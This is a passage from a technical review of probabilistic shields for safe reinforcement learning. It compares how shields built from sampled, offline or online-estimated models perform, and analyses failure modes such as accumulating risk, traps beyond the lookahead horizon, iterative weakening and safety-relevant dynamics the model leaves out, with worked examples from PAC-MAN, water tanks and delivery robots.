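| Media streaming, random danger | danger level never above 20 | 0.5 |
| Colour-bomb grid | never touch a bomb | 0.5 |
| Colour-bomb grid, with medics | after a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and still be with one a step later | 0.99 |
| Pacman | never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
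| Pacman, slippery | never meet the ghost | 0.5 |

They compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and one used the observed frequencies as if they were exact. The other two used intervals with 95% confidence for the whole model, one assuming that the graph was known and the other that a minimum probability was known. The number of samples ranged from 10 to 20,000 for each action in each state.

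The shields based on frequencies often missed the required probability when the number of samples was small or moderate, although their agents frequently earned high rewards, for example in Pacman. The interval shields met the requirement wherever they could be built. With few samples, they were far safer than necessary and their agents earned less. As the number of samples increased, the rewards approached those under the shield with the true probabilities.

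In slippery Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that even the safest behaviour might have broken the limit, so there was no interval shield to test. The version without a known graph also needed a minimum number of samples to rule out further transitions.

The frequencies are right on average, but the errors don't cancel out once an agent seeks reward. If the estimated risk of a shortcut is too high, the shield blocks it and the agent loses some reward. If the estimate is too low, the agent takes the shortcut and earns more, at a higher risk than the shield is meant to permit. This would also explain why high rewards and missed safety requirements occurred together.

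The tests are small, with 15 evaluation episodes and three training runs per setting. A policy that meets the ghost in 10% of its games would get through 15 games without meeting it about one time in five. The main evidence that the interval shields satisfy a 0.95 or 0.99 requirement is therefore the proof. It is easier to show by experiment that the frequency shields fail, at least where they missed the threshold by a wide margin.

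### When there is only an old data set

Some environments have no simulator, only records of what an earlier controller did. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from such records in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the user knows the graph and which states are unsafe, and they use Hoeffding's inequality to compute the intervals. The shield allows an action if its worst-case risk within the intervals is below a threshold. With the chosen confidence, every allowed action also meets the threshold in the real environment. Like the fixed cap, this threshold doesn't limit the total risk.

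The records cover only the actions the earlier controller took. An action it never tried gets probability intervals from almost 0 to 1, so the shield will usually block that action if it could lead to an accident. There may be states where no action meets the shield's threshold. The guarantee assumes this doesn't happen. When it does, the shield in practice allows the actions closest to the threshold, and the formal guarantee no longer applies.

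The experiments combined the shield with two methods that improve an existing policy using only recorded data, and each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. Shielding mostly helped when there was little data, and the benefit shrank as the data sets grew. The largest test was a 7 × 7 Pacman maze with two randomly moving ghosts and about 118,000 states. For every size of data set in this test, the average reward of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs. That is strong evidence that the shield prevents disastrous results caused by unlucky data. But the reward only includes a penalty for unsafe states, and the experiments didn't measure the share of runs that satisfied the threshold.

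### Learning the states as well

All the methods so far start with a list of reduced states. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, need only a function that extracts the safety-relevant observations, and they learn both the states and the probabilities from the agent's experience. Their environments are grids with pits and slippery tiles. The agent knows its coordinates, but the function reduces each position to the type of ground and the directions of any neighbouring pits. For example, position (1, 0) might become "ground c, pit to the right".

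The method then repeats three steps:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes under the current shield and records everything it does. The first shield allows every action.
2. A program removes the rewards from all the records so far, replaces the positions with observations, and learns an MDP from the result.
3. TEMPEST computes a new shield from this MDP.

The learning algorithm, IOALERGIA, first arranges the records in a tree. Records that begin with the same actions and observations share a branch until they diverge, and each branch carries a count of how many records follow it. The algorithm then merges points in the tree if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what happens after them. Finally, it divides the counts by their totals to get probabilities. During an episode, the shield works out its current state in the learned MDP by following the agent's actions and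 observations.

Two tiles with the same observation can be different places with different dangers, so the algorithm may need several states for one observation. It tells these states apart by what happened before. The extra states can make the learned model larger than the environment. In the three smallest grids with walls, the model had slightly more states than the grid had tiles, and the shield made hardly any difference. In the larger grids, the model was smaller than the environment and the shield helped. The authors suggest that the method is worthwhile when safety depends on only a small part of a large environment.

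The experiments used 24 grids, eight sizes of each of three layouts, with 30 repetitions and 30,000 training episodes. The shields looked two steps ahead and allowed an action if the probability of staying safe after taking it was at least 95% of the probability for the safest available action.

| Layout | Result with a learned shield |
|---|---|
| Zigzag path between pits | little difference in the three smallest grids; better on average from the fourth size on |
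| Slippery shortcuts | hardly any difference at any size |
| Walls | little difference in the three smallest grids; better in the larger ones |

In the fourth zigzag grid, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took roughly twice as long. In the largest grid with walls, all 30 shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents still did not after 30,000. But in the largest zigzag grid, the number of accidents under the shield varied widely between runs until the end of training. The authors suspect that some of the learned models missed safety-relevant information.

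The method guarantees that the learned MDP approaches the true one as the number of records grows without limit, but it gives no guarantee for a finite number. The agent also has to fall into some pits before the model can contain any. During training, the shield assumes that an untried action leaves the agent's state unchanged and therefore allows it, because otherwise the agent would never explore. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming instead that every untried action leads to a violation.

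*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also builds shields by learning automata, but it assumes that the agent's and the environment's actions together determine the outcome, and leaves probabilistic systems to future work. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), learned models can support provable safety if they come with formal guarantees of accuracy. Intervals with a known confidence level provide such a guarantee, unlike IOALERGIA's point estimates.

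### Estimating during training

A robot in a real warehouse can't sample every state in advance, and there may be no old records. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the graph is known. The agent uses Q-learning and counts every transition as it learns. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the model from the counts and computes a new shield. If no action meets the shield's threshold, the shield allows the actions whose risk is close to the lowest available.

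A shield can use an interval in two ways. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield is safer if the estimate is poor, but it can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from an untried one. It therefore tends to prevent the exploration that would prove an action safe.

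Brorholt and colleagues get round this by letting the agent explore without the shield. In 5% of steps, it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones, so the shield doesn't fully protect it during training, even if the model is accurate. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent tended to stop exploring as soon as the shield had accepted one route, and in two of the five environments it missed better routes.

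They compared three ways of estimating the probabilities. One uses Hoeffding intervals and is the only one with a guarantee for finite data. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square root.) Another gives point estimates that start from the assumption that all possible next states are equally likely. The default method, linearly updating intervals, starts with a wide interval and a number that expresses how many observations this starting interval is worth. As long as the data agree with the current intervals, each end moves according to

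$$\text{new end} = \frac{m \cdot \text{old end} + k}{m + n},$$

where $m$ is that number and $k$ of $n$ samples led to the state in question. If the data conflict with the intervals, a smaller $m$ applies, so the old values count for less.

In a constructed example, the starting interval is 0.01 to 0.99, $m = 10$, and the agent slips in 20 of 100 attempts. The new interval is 0.18 to 0.27. Hoeffding's inequality with $\tau = 0.05$ gives 0.06 to 0.34, and the interval would be wider after splitting the error over all transitions. The narrower interval makes the shield useful sooner, but it excludes a true slip probability of 0.15, which would be quite compatible with the data.

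The table shows the policies after training with a robust shield, the default intervals, a risk threshold of 5% and a horizon of 100 steps. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions.

| Environment | Danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | slipping into holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
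| Crossroads | a road with a small risk at every step | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | being dragged into a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The shield made the most difference in the last two environments. Without it, 40.1% of episodes in Crossroads and 99.2% in Gravity were unsafe, even though the agent received a penalty for violations. The unshielded agent also received higher rewards, 9.57 and 30.35, because the dangerous routes gave large rewards. In Gravity, an agent whose shield used the true probabilities received a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes, so estimating the model reduced the reward by more than half at a similar level of safety.

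In Aircraft, the share of unsafe episodes exceeded the 5% threshold. The other plane moves at random, so it takes more data to learn than a stationary hole, and the shield mostly relied on its fallback rule. Surprisingly, robust shields were not always safer than optimistic ones here. An agent that finds a mediocre route early collects data along it, which then makes the route look safer than alternatives with little data. The robust shield keeps the agent on that route even if a safer one exists.

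Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the reward in Antlion fell from 5.27 to −10.74 and the share of unsafe episodes rose from 4.5% to 9.7%. In Sinkholes, the reward rose to 78.71, but the share of unsafe episodes also rose, to 5.4%. No update interval was best in all five environments.

The point estimates made the agent too cautious in Antlion, where it rarely left the area around its starting point. In the tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, point estimates had made shields too lax. The starting assumption probably explains the difference. With the paper's settings, an action with one safe and one unsafe outcome starts with an estimated risk of 0.5. The estimate is still 0.32 after ten attempts without an accident, and it reaches 0.05 only after 162.

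### One machine beside a crossing

A constructed example shows how the methods differ. A cleaning machine stands beside a crossing. When the agent drives through, the machine either stays where it is or pulls out and hits the agent. The agent can also take a risk-free detour. The shield allows risks of up to 0.05, so it should let the agent through if the machine is calm and pulls out with probability 0.02, but block the crossing if the machine is restless and pulls out with probability 0.10. Nobody knows which kind of machine it is. The intervals in the table use $\tau = 0.05$.

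| Source of the machine's behaviour | Calm machine | Restless machine |
|---|---|---|
| worst case | blocks | blocks |
| frequency in 10 passes | allows in 82% of data sets | allows in 35% of data sets |
| interval from 10 passes | blocks | blocks |
| interval from 1,000 passes | almost always allows | almost always blocks |

The worst-case model needs no data, but it sends the agent on the detour even if the machine is switched off. Even beside the restless machine, the observed collision frequency after ten passes is zero with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. The upper end of the interval after ten passes is at least 0.31 whatever the count, so the shield waits for more evidence. After 1,000 passes beside the calm machine, a typical count of 20 collisions gives an interval from 0.012 to 0.031, which is low enough.

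With the settings used by Tappler and colleagues, automata learning would at first let the agent through, because it treats untried actions as harmless during training. If the agent drove through once per episode, the restless machine would hit it about 100 times before the program built its first real shield. By then, the estimate would be good enough for the shield to block the crossing.

A robust shield that updates during training would block the crossing at first, so the agent would drive through only when exploring at random. With two actions and a random choice in 5% of steps, this happens on one visit in 40. For the calm machine, the upper end of the interval typically falls below 0.05 after 200 to 300 passes, so establishing that the crossing is safe enough takes roughly 10,000 visits, with about five collisions. An optimistic shield would allow the crossing from the start. Beside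 the restless machine, it would close the crossing after a little over 100 passes and about ten collisions. If even five collisions are too many, the passes have to come from a simulator or old records. Without either, the worst-case model is the only one of these that can be used safely.

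## What can go wrong even when the fragment is right?

Even with a perfect model, a shielded agent can have more accidents than its designer intended, walk into a trap or never finish its task. These failures come from the rule that turns risks into permissions, so the designer can predict them from the shield's model. The model and the rule determine the highest probability of a violation for any agent that takes only permitted actions, and the designer can compute it. If the fragment is an exact quotient, the real probability can't exceed this maximum, so an accident rate well above it suggests that the model is wrong. A rate below it is only weak evidence that the model is right, because few agents take every risk they are allowed.

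### Risks that add up

The 2025 review gives an example with a harmless action A and an action B that carries a 10% risk. The risk of disaster over four steps can reach about 34%, even though the limit is 10%. Disaster in 34 of 100 runs would therefore be no reason to suspect the model, but disaster in 60 would be.

Könighofer and colleagues consider three options for B at the second step: the shield can always allow it, allow it only if the agent took A at the first step, or never allow it. Never allowing B keeps the total risk within the limit here, but in other environments the same rule can block every action even though safe behaviour exists. They choose to always allow B, objecting that a shield with memory blocks actions because of earlier risks, even when those risks led to no harm.

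Whether that objection holds depends on what the limit covers. If it caps the chance of an accident in the next few steps, past luck is irrelevant. If it caps the chance of an accident over the whole run, an agent that survives B can't be allowed any more risk, because the 10% of runs that ended in an accident have already used up the limit.

The risk budget described earlier comes from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which calls it a safety level and stores it as part of the state. In the review's example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, its next budget $q$ has to satisfy

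$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times q \le 0.1,$$

so $q = 0$, and only A remains. With a limit of 0.2, the budget would be 0.111 after the first B and 0.012 after the second. The agent could then take B at the third step with a probability of about 12%, which would bring the total risk to exactly 0.2.

To set these budgets, the shield needs the lowest achievable risk from every state over an unlimited run, and must not underestimate that risk. The usual algorithm, value iteration, starts at zero for all safe states and works upwards, so stopping it early may give too low a value. (After $h$ rounds, it has computed exactly the $h$-step risk $x_h$ that other shields use.) The experiments therefore use interval iteration, which also provides an upper bound.

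Like the later version with probability intervals, this shield keeps the total risk within the limit and can preserve the best safe policy. It requires knowing the safety dynamics exactly, which the authors call a strong assumption.

The shield was tested in six small environments with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest was a Pacman maze with more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The baselines included CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common methods that train an agent to respect a limit without blocking any actions. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and clearly outperformed both methods in every environment. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent in two grids where the direct route runs too close to lava, because it had to find a longer way round.

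### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Ideally, a shield would keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that is already safe. A shield based on the safety game achieves both when the limit is zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that achieving both is impossible in general for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a tiny model. The agent's first step takes it to state $s_1$ or $s_2$, with probability 0.5 each. In either state, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to end in disaster. The limit on the total risk is 0.5.

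| Agent | Choice in $s_1$ | Choice in $s_2$ | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disastrous | disastrous | 1 | no |
| 2 | disastrous | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | harmless | disastrous | 0.5 | yes |

A safe shield must change what agent 1 does in at least one of the two states. Suppose it does so in $s_1$. When agent 2 reaches $s_1$, it has the same history and proposes the same action as agent 1, so the shield also interferes with agent 2, even though agent 2 is safe. If the shield interferes in $s_2$ instead, it obstructs agent 3, which is also safe, for the same reason.

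More memory or computing power wouldn't help, because the shield would need to know what the agent would have done in the state it didn't reach. For limits other than 0.5, the authors add a random step before the model, choosing its probabilities so that the remaining limit is again 0.5.

A budget shield can still preserve the best safe policy because it makes the agent commit to budgets in advance. Agent 2 would assign a budget of 1 to $s_1$ and 0 to $s_2$, and agent 3 would do the opposite. These budgets give the shield the information it was missing, but only an agent that has learned to set budgets can provide them, so a shield for an arbitrary finished policy doesn't have that information.

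Without such a commitment, the shield has to assume something about the other branch. The paper's optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour, so it never blocks a safe agent, but it lets agent 1 take the disastrous action in both states. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks both disastrous actions. A third option is to decide beforehand which state may use up the allowance. If the disastrous action is allowed only in $s_1$, the shield is safe and can't permit anything more without becoming unsafe, but it obstructs agent 3.

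Such shields can be built from the agent's own behaviour. The shield starts out strict and adds the choices the agent proposes, one at a time, as long as the worst behaviour it permits stays within the limit. A new choice takes effect only in the next episode. If it took effect immediately, the shield would permit the disastrous action in whichever state came up, and the total risk would be 1.

The table shows some of their results for an agent that maximises reward and ignores safety. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The per-action shield limits how far each action's risk may exceed that of the safest available action.

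| Environment | Limit | No shield | Strict shield | Per-action shield | Shield built online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.047 (84%) |
| Small drone grid | 0.05 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.001 (21%) | 0.049 (25%) |
| Small drone grid | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Large drone grid | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) |

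In the first three rows, the per-action shield behaves almost like no shield or almost like the strict one. In the last row, it does better than the online shield on both measures, but this wasn't guaranteed. The ratio rule from Jansen and colleagues (2020) allowed no risky choice in any of these environments at any threshold, because a risk-free policy always existed.

The online shield has to store the agent's history, which took up to about 430 megabytes in these tests. Its guarantee also assumes the whole MDP is known. According to the paper, the method should extend to a safety-relevant quotient, but this is left to future work.

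### Traps beyond the horizon

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can miss a danger that is already unavoidable. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a robot that looks two steps ahead. The robot can avoid a nearby vat of acid, but it can't tell that a conveyor belt leads to another vat.

Suppose the acid is six steps away when the robot decides to step onto the belt, and it can't get off once it is on. A shield with a horizon of six blocks the move, but one with a horizon of five computes a risk of zero and allows it. One step later, the risk is 1 for every action, and blocking actions no longer helps. The encircled PAC-MAN in the four-ghost maze was in a similar position.

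The horizon therefore has to cover the longest possible delay between a point of no return and the accident. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) makes this point about bounded prescience shielding, which looks ahead by running the agent's training simulator. An agent that starts in a safe state can still end up in an unsafe one if the delay is longer than the horizon. Shields based on the safety game don't have this problem, because they have no horizon.

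The computation needed grows quickly as the shield looks further ahead. In the worst case, bounded prescience shielding has to check every path up to the horizon. With five actions per step and no randomness, there are about 9.8 million paths of ten steps and 30.5 billion of 15. Latent shielding, proposed in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, looks 15 steps ahead by simulating the agent's learned policy in a compressed, learned model of the environment. The 2023 paper still describes this as fairly short-sighted.

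Another solution is to check the agent's state at the end of the horizon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes model predictive shielding, which permits an action only if a backup policy could then bring the agent, within a set number of steps, to a state from which it can stay safe forever. No such state exists on the belt, so even a two-step check would keep the robot off it. However, someone has to supply the backup policy and the set of permanently safe states. The check also blocks a harmless route if the nearest permanently safe state is too far away to reach in the set number of steps.

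A shield that computes risks can similarly start the calculation from an upper bound on each state's risk over an unlimited horizon, instead of from zero, so it never underestimates the danger. But if an accident will eventually happen whatever the agent does, as in many of the examples by Jansen and colleagues, this bound is 1 everywhere and the shield can't tell good actions from bad ones. Such environments need a finite horizon, which makes a trap possible.

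### Safe but stuck

A safety property like "never collide" allows a robot to wait forever at the entrance to a corridor. If other robots keep moving through the corridor, the shield may never let it enter.

"The robot eventually arrives" is what Könighofer and colleagues call a liveness property, rather than a safety property. A shield can't enforce it directly, but it can keep the agent out of states from which it can no longer arrive, such as those where the battery is too low for the rest of the route. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) presents a shield that blocks both dangerous states and such dead ends. The agent still has to try the routes that remain open, and the review suggests ensuring this with a fixed share of random exploration. A deadline would also rule out endless waiting, but it would make the model larger.

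How much a shield hinders the task depends on how good the allowed alternatives are. In one game in the 2022 paper, the agent could usually replace a blocked action with an equally good one, so its average reward was similar with and without the shield. But in the review's wind experiment, the zero-risk shield forced the drone into a long detour. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can slow learning by keeping the agent away from unsafe states, since experience of such states can help it generalise.

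### What it costs to weaken the shield

Jansen and colleagues offer two remedies for an agent that gets stuck. If the goal is known and can be written in temporal logic, the designer can add it to the specification, but the shield's model then has to grow to account for the task. The other remedy, iterative weakening, temporarily lowers $\delta$ when progress stalls.

Accepting a larger risk once can be safer than repeatedly taking a smaller one. In a made-up example, waiting at a crossing has a 0.1% risk of an accident each time, passing behind another robot has a 2% risk, and passing in front of it has a 40% risk. An agent that waits 100 times has a 9.5% chance of an accident, almost five times the risk of passing behind the other robot once.

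However, the ratio rule makes it hard to weaken the shield by the right amount. It permits an action if $\delta$ times the action's risk is at most 0.001, the lowest risk available here.

| δ | Highest permitted risk | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | wait |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | wait |
| 0.04 | 0.025 | wait, pass behind |
| 0 | no limit | all three |

If the shield lowers $\delta$ from 0.5 in steps of 0.1, it permits only waiting until $\delta$ reaches 0, where it permits everything. Halving $\delta$ each time works better, because the fourth halving gives 0.031, which lets the agent pass behind the other robot but not in front.

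If waiting carries no risk, no step size works, because the ratio rule blocks every risky action until $\delta$ reaches 0. An agent hiding in a safe corner is in this situation, which weakening is meant to resolve. The published description sets no lower limit for $\delta$. A fixed cap of 0.03 would avoid the problem by letting the agent pass behind the other robot from the start, but never in front.

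Weakening can also interfere with learning. According to the review, algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one if its restrictions don't change over time. Iterative weakening changes the restrictions depending on what the agent does. An agent could learn to stand still until the shield permits a rewarding but risky action, and the rule can't distinguish this from being stuck.

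Finally, the extra risks add up. If the robot passes behind others 50 times during a shift, at a risk of 0.02 each time, the chance of at least one accident is 64%. Resetting $\delta$ after each crossing doesn't reduce that chance, but a budget for the whole shift would, because every crossing would count against it. If only the crossings are counted, a budget of 0.1 allows five of them, with a total risk of 9.6%. After that, the robot would have to wait until the way is clear or until a person decides that the delivery is worth a larger budget.

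## What breaks when omitted dynamics affect safety?

A designer can use the shield's own model to predict accumulating risks and traps beyond the horizon. An omitted dependency, which is an influence on safety that exists in the environment but not in the model, is harder to anticipate because every calculation leaves it out. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can't prevent accidents caused by a safety-relevant aspect that its model doesn't capture. The original arcade version of PAC-MAN has such a dependency, even though PAC-MAN is the standard example of a game whose dots don't matter for safety.

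### Dots that change the danger

The arcade maze contains 244 dots. Blinky, the red ghost, chases PAC-MAN by heading for his current position. According to Pittman's *The Pac-Man Dossier*, Blinky speeds up as the dots disappear. On the first level, he becomes at least as fast as PAC-MAN when 20 dots remain, and faster when 10 remain. Pittman checked the rules against the original machine's program code, and Montfort (2009), in *The Fruit of the Tree of Pac-Man Knowledge*, describes the dossier as containing everything known about the game.

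Jansen and colleagues based their experiments on a different implementation, a teaching version from the University of California, Berkeley, so the arcade rules aren't evidence that their model was wrong. The rules illustrate what could go wrong with a shield built for the arcade machine if its model left out the dots.

Besides Blinky's speed, the dots affect PAC-MAN's own speed and the number of ghosts in the maze. PAC-MAN stops for a sixtieth of a second whenever he eats a dot. On the first level, he moves at 80% of his maximum speed through empty corridors and at about 71% through corridors full of dots, while the ghosts normally move at 75%. His lead over a ghost behind him therefore grows by one tile for every 16 he travels in an empty corridor, and shrinks by one for about every 18 in a full one. Also on the first level, a ghost called Inky normally leaves the pen once PAC-MAN has eaten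 30 dots, and another called Clyde leaves after 60 more.

Some omissions only make a shield too cautious. Four of the dots are "energizers", which on early levels slow the ghosts for a few seconds and let PAC-MAN eat them. A model without energizers overstates the danger during that time.

Adding the number of remaining dots to the model wouldn't be enough to predict Blinky's speed. If PAC-MAN loses a life, Blinky returns to his normal speed until Clyde heads for the exit of the pen, and on later levels he speeds up with more dots remaining. To predict the number of dots, the model would also need to track which tiles still have one. There are up to $2^{244}$ possible arrangements of dots, and the safety-only model was meant to avoid tracking them.

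### What the shield does after a mismatch

Suppose a shield computes risks from the positions of PAC-MAN and the ghosts, using their normal speeds. PAC-MAN is running through empty corridors with Blinky behind him and ten dots left. Blinky speeds up when few dots remain, so he is catching up, although the model predicts that he will fall further behind. The shield keeps returning the risks for a slower ghost, and the lookup doesn't fail because the positions are ordinary. The shield uses the new positions at every step, so the computed risk rises once Blinky gets close, but by then PAC-MAN may have no way to escape.

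A shield based on a safety game can fail more abruptly. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, each state is a pair $(q, m)$, where $q$ belongs to the automaton for the safety property and $m$ to the automaton for the environment model. The agent wins if the game always stays in the set

$$\{(q,m) : q \text{ is safe, or } m \text{ is the model's error state}\}.$$

The model enters its error state when the environment does something the model rules out. It is reasonable to count this as a win for the agent when computing the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. If it didn't count as a win, the opponent could win by making an impossible move, and there would be no winning region.

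At run time, the same rule makes the shield allow every action after a mismatch, because the agent has already won the game, whatever happens to $q$. In the water tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such outcomes into a single "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. The shield allows every action that leads to a winning state, and in paradise every action does, so a post-shield would pass on every action unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a mismatch proves the model wrong, but their shield gives no warning because it outputs only an action or a list of allowed actions.

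In a constructed case, the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open. A pressure surge adds 4 litres in one second, although the model allows a rise of at most 2. The surge ends immediately and 54 litres is a safe level, but the shield is now in the paradise state. An hour later, the shield lets the agent open the valve at 98 litres, and the tank overflows under normal inflow.

A shield that looked up the current water level every second would have resumed its usual restrictions at 54 litres, though it would still not protect against a surge at 97 litres. In the arcade game, a shield with a paradise state would switch off the first time Blinky moved one tile farther than the model allowed, and PAC-MAN could then walk into any of the four ghosts.

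### Why more data does not help

The problem is harder to spot in a model estimated from data, because the estimate can be accurate and still be wrong for the agent. In a constructed example, a delivery robot can cross a hospital hall or take a slower corridor. The corridor carries a collision risk of 0.03. Crossing the hall carries a risk of 0.01 when the floor is dry and 0.40 just after cleaning, when it is wet. The shield's model has no variable for the wet floor. Engineers estimate the risk in a realistic simulator by sending the robot across at random times, and the floor is wet in 5% of these crossings. The expected share of collisions is

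$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.0295.$$

The table shows typical results, with 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for this one probability. The shield allows the hall if the interval's upper end is at most 0.05.

| Sampled crossings | Collisions | Interval | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 0.011 to 0.064 | blocks the hall |
| 2,000 | 59 | 0.023 to 0.038 | allows it |
| 20,000 | 590 | 0.027 to 0.032 | allows it |

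More data makes the shield less safe here. With 200 samples, sampling error leaves the interval so wide that the shield keeps the robot out of the hall. With 20,000, the interval is narrow and contains neither of the two risks the robot actually faces. It correctly estimates the average risk only for a robot that meets a wet floor in 5% of its crossings.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shields are safe if the true probabilities of the reduced model lie inside the learned intervals. Here, the merged states break the exact-quotient condition, so the reduced model has no single true probability for the intervals to contain. Their experiments used a correct abstraction map, so they measured sampling error but not the effect of a missing feature.

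A trained agent is unlikely to cross at random times. Suppose people avoid the hall while the floor is wet, so the agent can cross faster and earn more reward. The agent can observe whether the hall is empty, and it learns to arrive just after cleaning. If a fraction $q$ of its crossings are on a wet floor, its average risk is $0.01 + 0.39q$.

| Share of crossings on a wet floor | True risk per crossing |
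|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0295 |
| 10% | 0.049 |
| 50% | 0.205 |
| 90% | 0.361 |

At 90%, the risk is 12 times the estimate and seven times the limit, even though the shield allowed every crossing. The reward happens to be correlated with the hidden condition, so the agent runs this risk without seeking out danger. Early in training, when the agent's timing is still close to random, the collision rate would be about 3%, as the model predicts, but it would rise as the agent got better at its task.

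A penalty for collisions can teach the agent to avoid the wet floor, because the agent can learn from what it observes even if the shield can't. Suppose a fast crossing earns 5 extra points. The wet floor adds 0.39 to the probability of a collision, so waiting for a dry floor gives a higher expected return only if the penalty exceeds $5/0.39$, or about 13 points. With a penalty of 10, the agent keeps choosing the wet floor. With a penalty of 20, it learns to avoid it, but only after some collisions. Safety then depends on the size of the penalty, which the shield was supposed to prevent.

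The shield can even overrule an agent that has learned which route is safer. If the limit is 0.02, both routes exceed it, and a shield that falls back on the least risky action will choose the hall, at 0.0295, over the corridor, at 0.03. When the floor is wet, the shield therefore forces the robot to take a risk of 0.40 in the hall instead of 0.03 in the corridor. Something similar may have happened in Yang and colleagues' car-racing game, where the agent did worse with a conventional shield that couldn't measure speed than with no shield.

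Including the right variable helps only if the shield can measure it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Suppose the hospital robot's shield blocks the hall whenever a camera reports a wet floor, but the camera misses 20% of wet floors and never mistakes a dry one. For a robot arriving at random times, only about 1% of the crossings the shield allows are on a wet floor, and the average risk is 0.014. For the agent that arrives when the floor is wet 90% of the time, the share is

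$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.20}{0.90 \times 0.20 + 0.10} \approx 0.64,$$

and the average risk is 0.26. A detector that looks adequate on random data can therefore be inadequate for a trained agent.

### How a small error grows with the horizon

A large error like the one in the hall causes trouble in a single step, but a small one can also matter if it recurs. The usual measure of one-step error is total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let $\eta$ be the largest such distance, over all full states and actions, between the real and modelled distributions over next reduced states. Assume the model has the right labels and available actions, and let $e_h$ be the largest error in the model's minimal risk over $h$ steps.

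The error in the risk of an action has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\xi}\big(P^{\alpha}(s,a)(\xi)-\hat P(\alpha(s),a)(\xi)\big)\,\hat x_{h-1}(\xi)}_{\text{wrong probabilities for this step}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{u}P(s,a)(u)\,\big(x_{h-1}(u)-\hat x_{h-1}(\alpha(u))\big)}_{\text{wrong risks for later steps}}$$

Here $P^{\alpha}(s,a)(\xi)$ is the real probability of landing in any full state that the map merges into $\xi$. The size of the left-hand part is at most $\eta$, because the risks $\hat x_{h-1}$ lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand part is an average of errors that are each at most $e_{h-1}$. Taking the minimum over actions can't increase the largest error, so

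$$e_h \le \eta + e_{h-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad e_h \le h\eta.$$

In a constructed example, a robot drives along a narrow walkway and falls off with probability 0.001 at each step, or 0.003 in rain. The model leaves out the rain, so $\eta = 0.002$. The table shows the risks when it rains throughout.

| Steps | Risk in the model | Real risk | Error | Bound $h\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
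| 10 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.260 | 0.164 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.950 | 0.318 | 2 |

The bound is almost exact at ten steps but uninformative at 1,000, since no probability can be wrong by more than 1. It becomes uninformative much sooner when the omission is large. On the wet hospital floor, $\eta$ is about 0.37, so the bound exceeds 1 after three steps.

Jansen and colleagues give this as one reason for using a short horizon. With ten steps, each risk on the walkway is wrong by at most 0.02. But a short horizon limits only the error in the computed risk, and a robot that drives 1,000 steps in the rain still has a 95% chance of falling. Shortening the horizon also makes it easier to miss a trap, so a designer who doubts the model can't just choose the shortest horizon.

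Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have a similar term, $T\eta$, in a bound on lost reward for their learned models, where $T$ is the number of steps before the agent switches to a policy known to be safe. Their safety guarantee doesn't need this term because the shield uses the worst-case probabilities in its intervals. If a hidden condition pushes the real probabilities outside those intervals, the error affects safety too.

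### Ghosts with modes and memory

A behaviour model can easily omit something, because an adversary's next move may depend on more than the positions of the adversary and the other agents. Jansen and colleagues predict that move from the adversary's position and the agent's zone. Predicting the ghosts in the arcade game would require more information, because each ghost heads for a different target when chasing PAC-MAN.

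| Ghost | Target while chasing | Missing from a model with only position and zone |
|---|---|---|
| Blinky | PAC-MAN's tile | number of dots left, which changes his speed |
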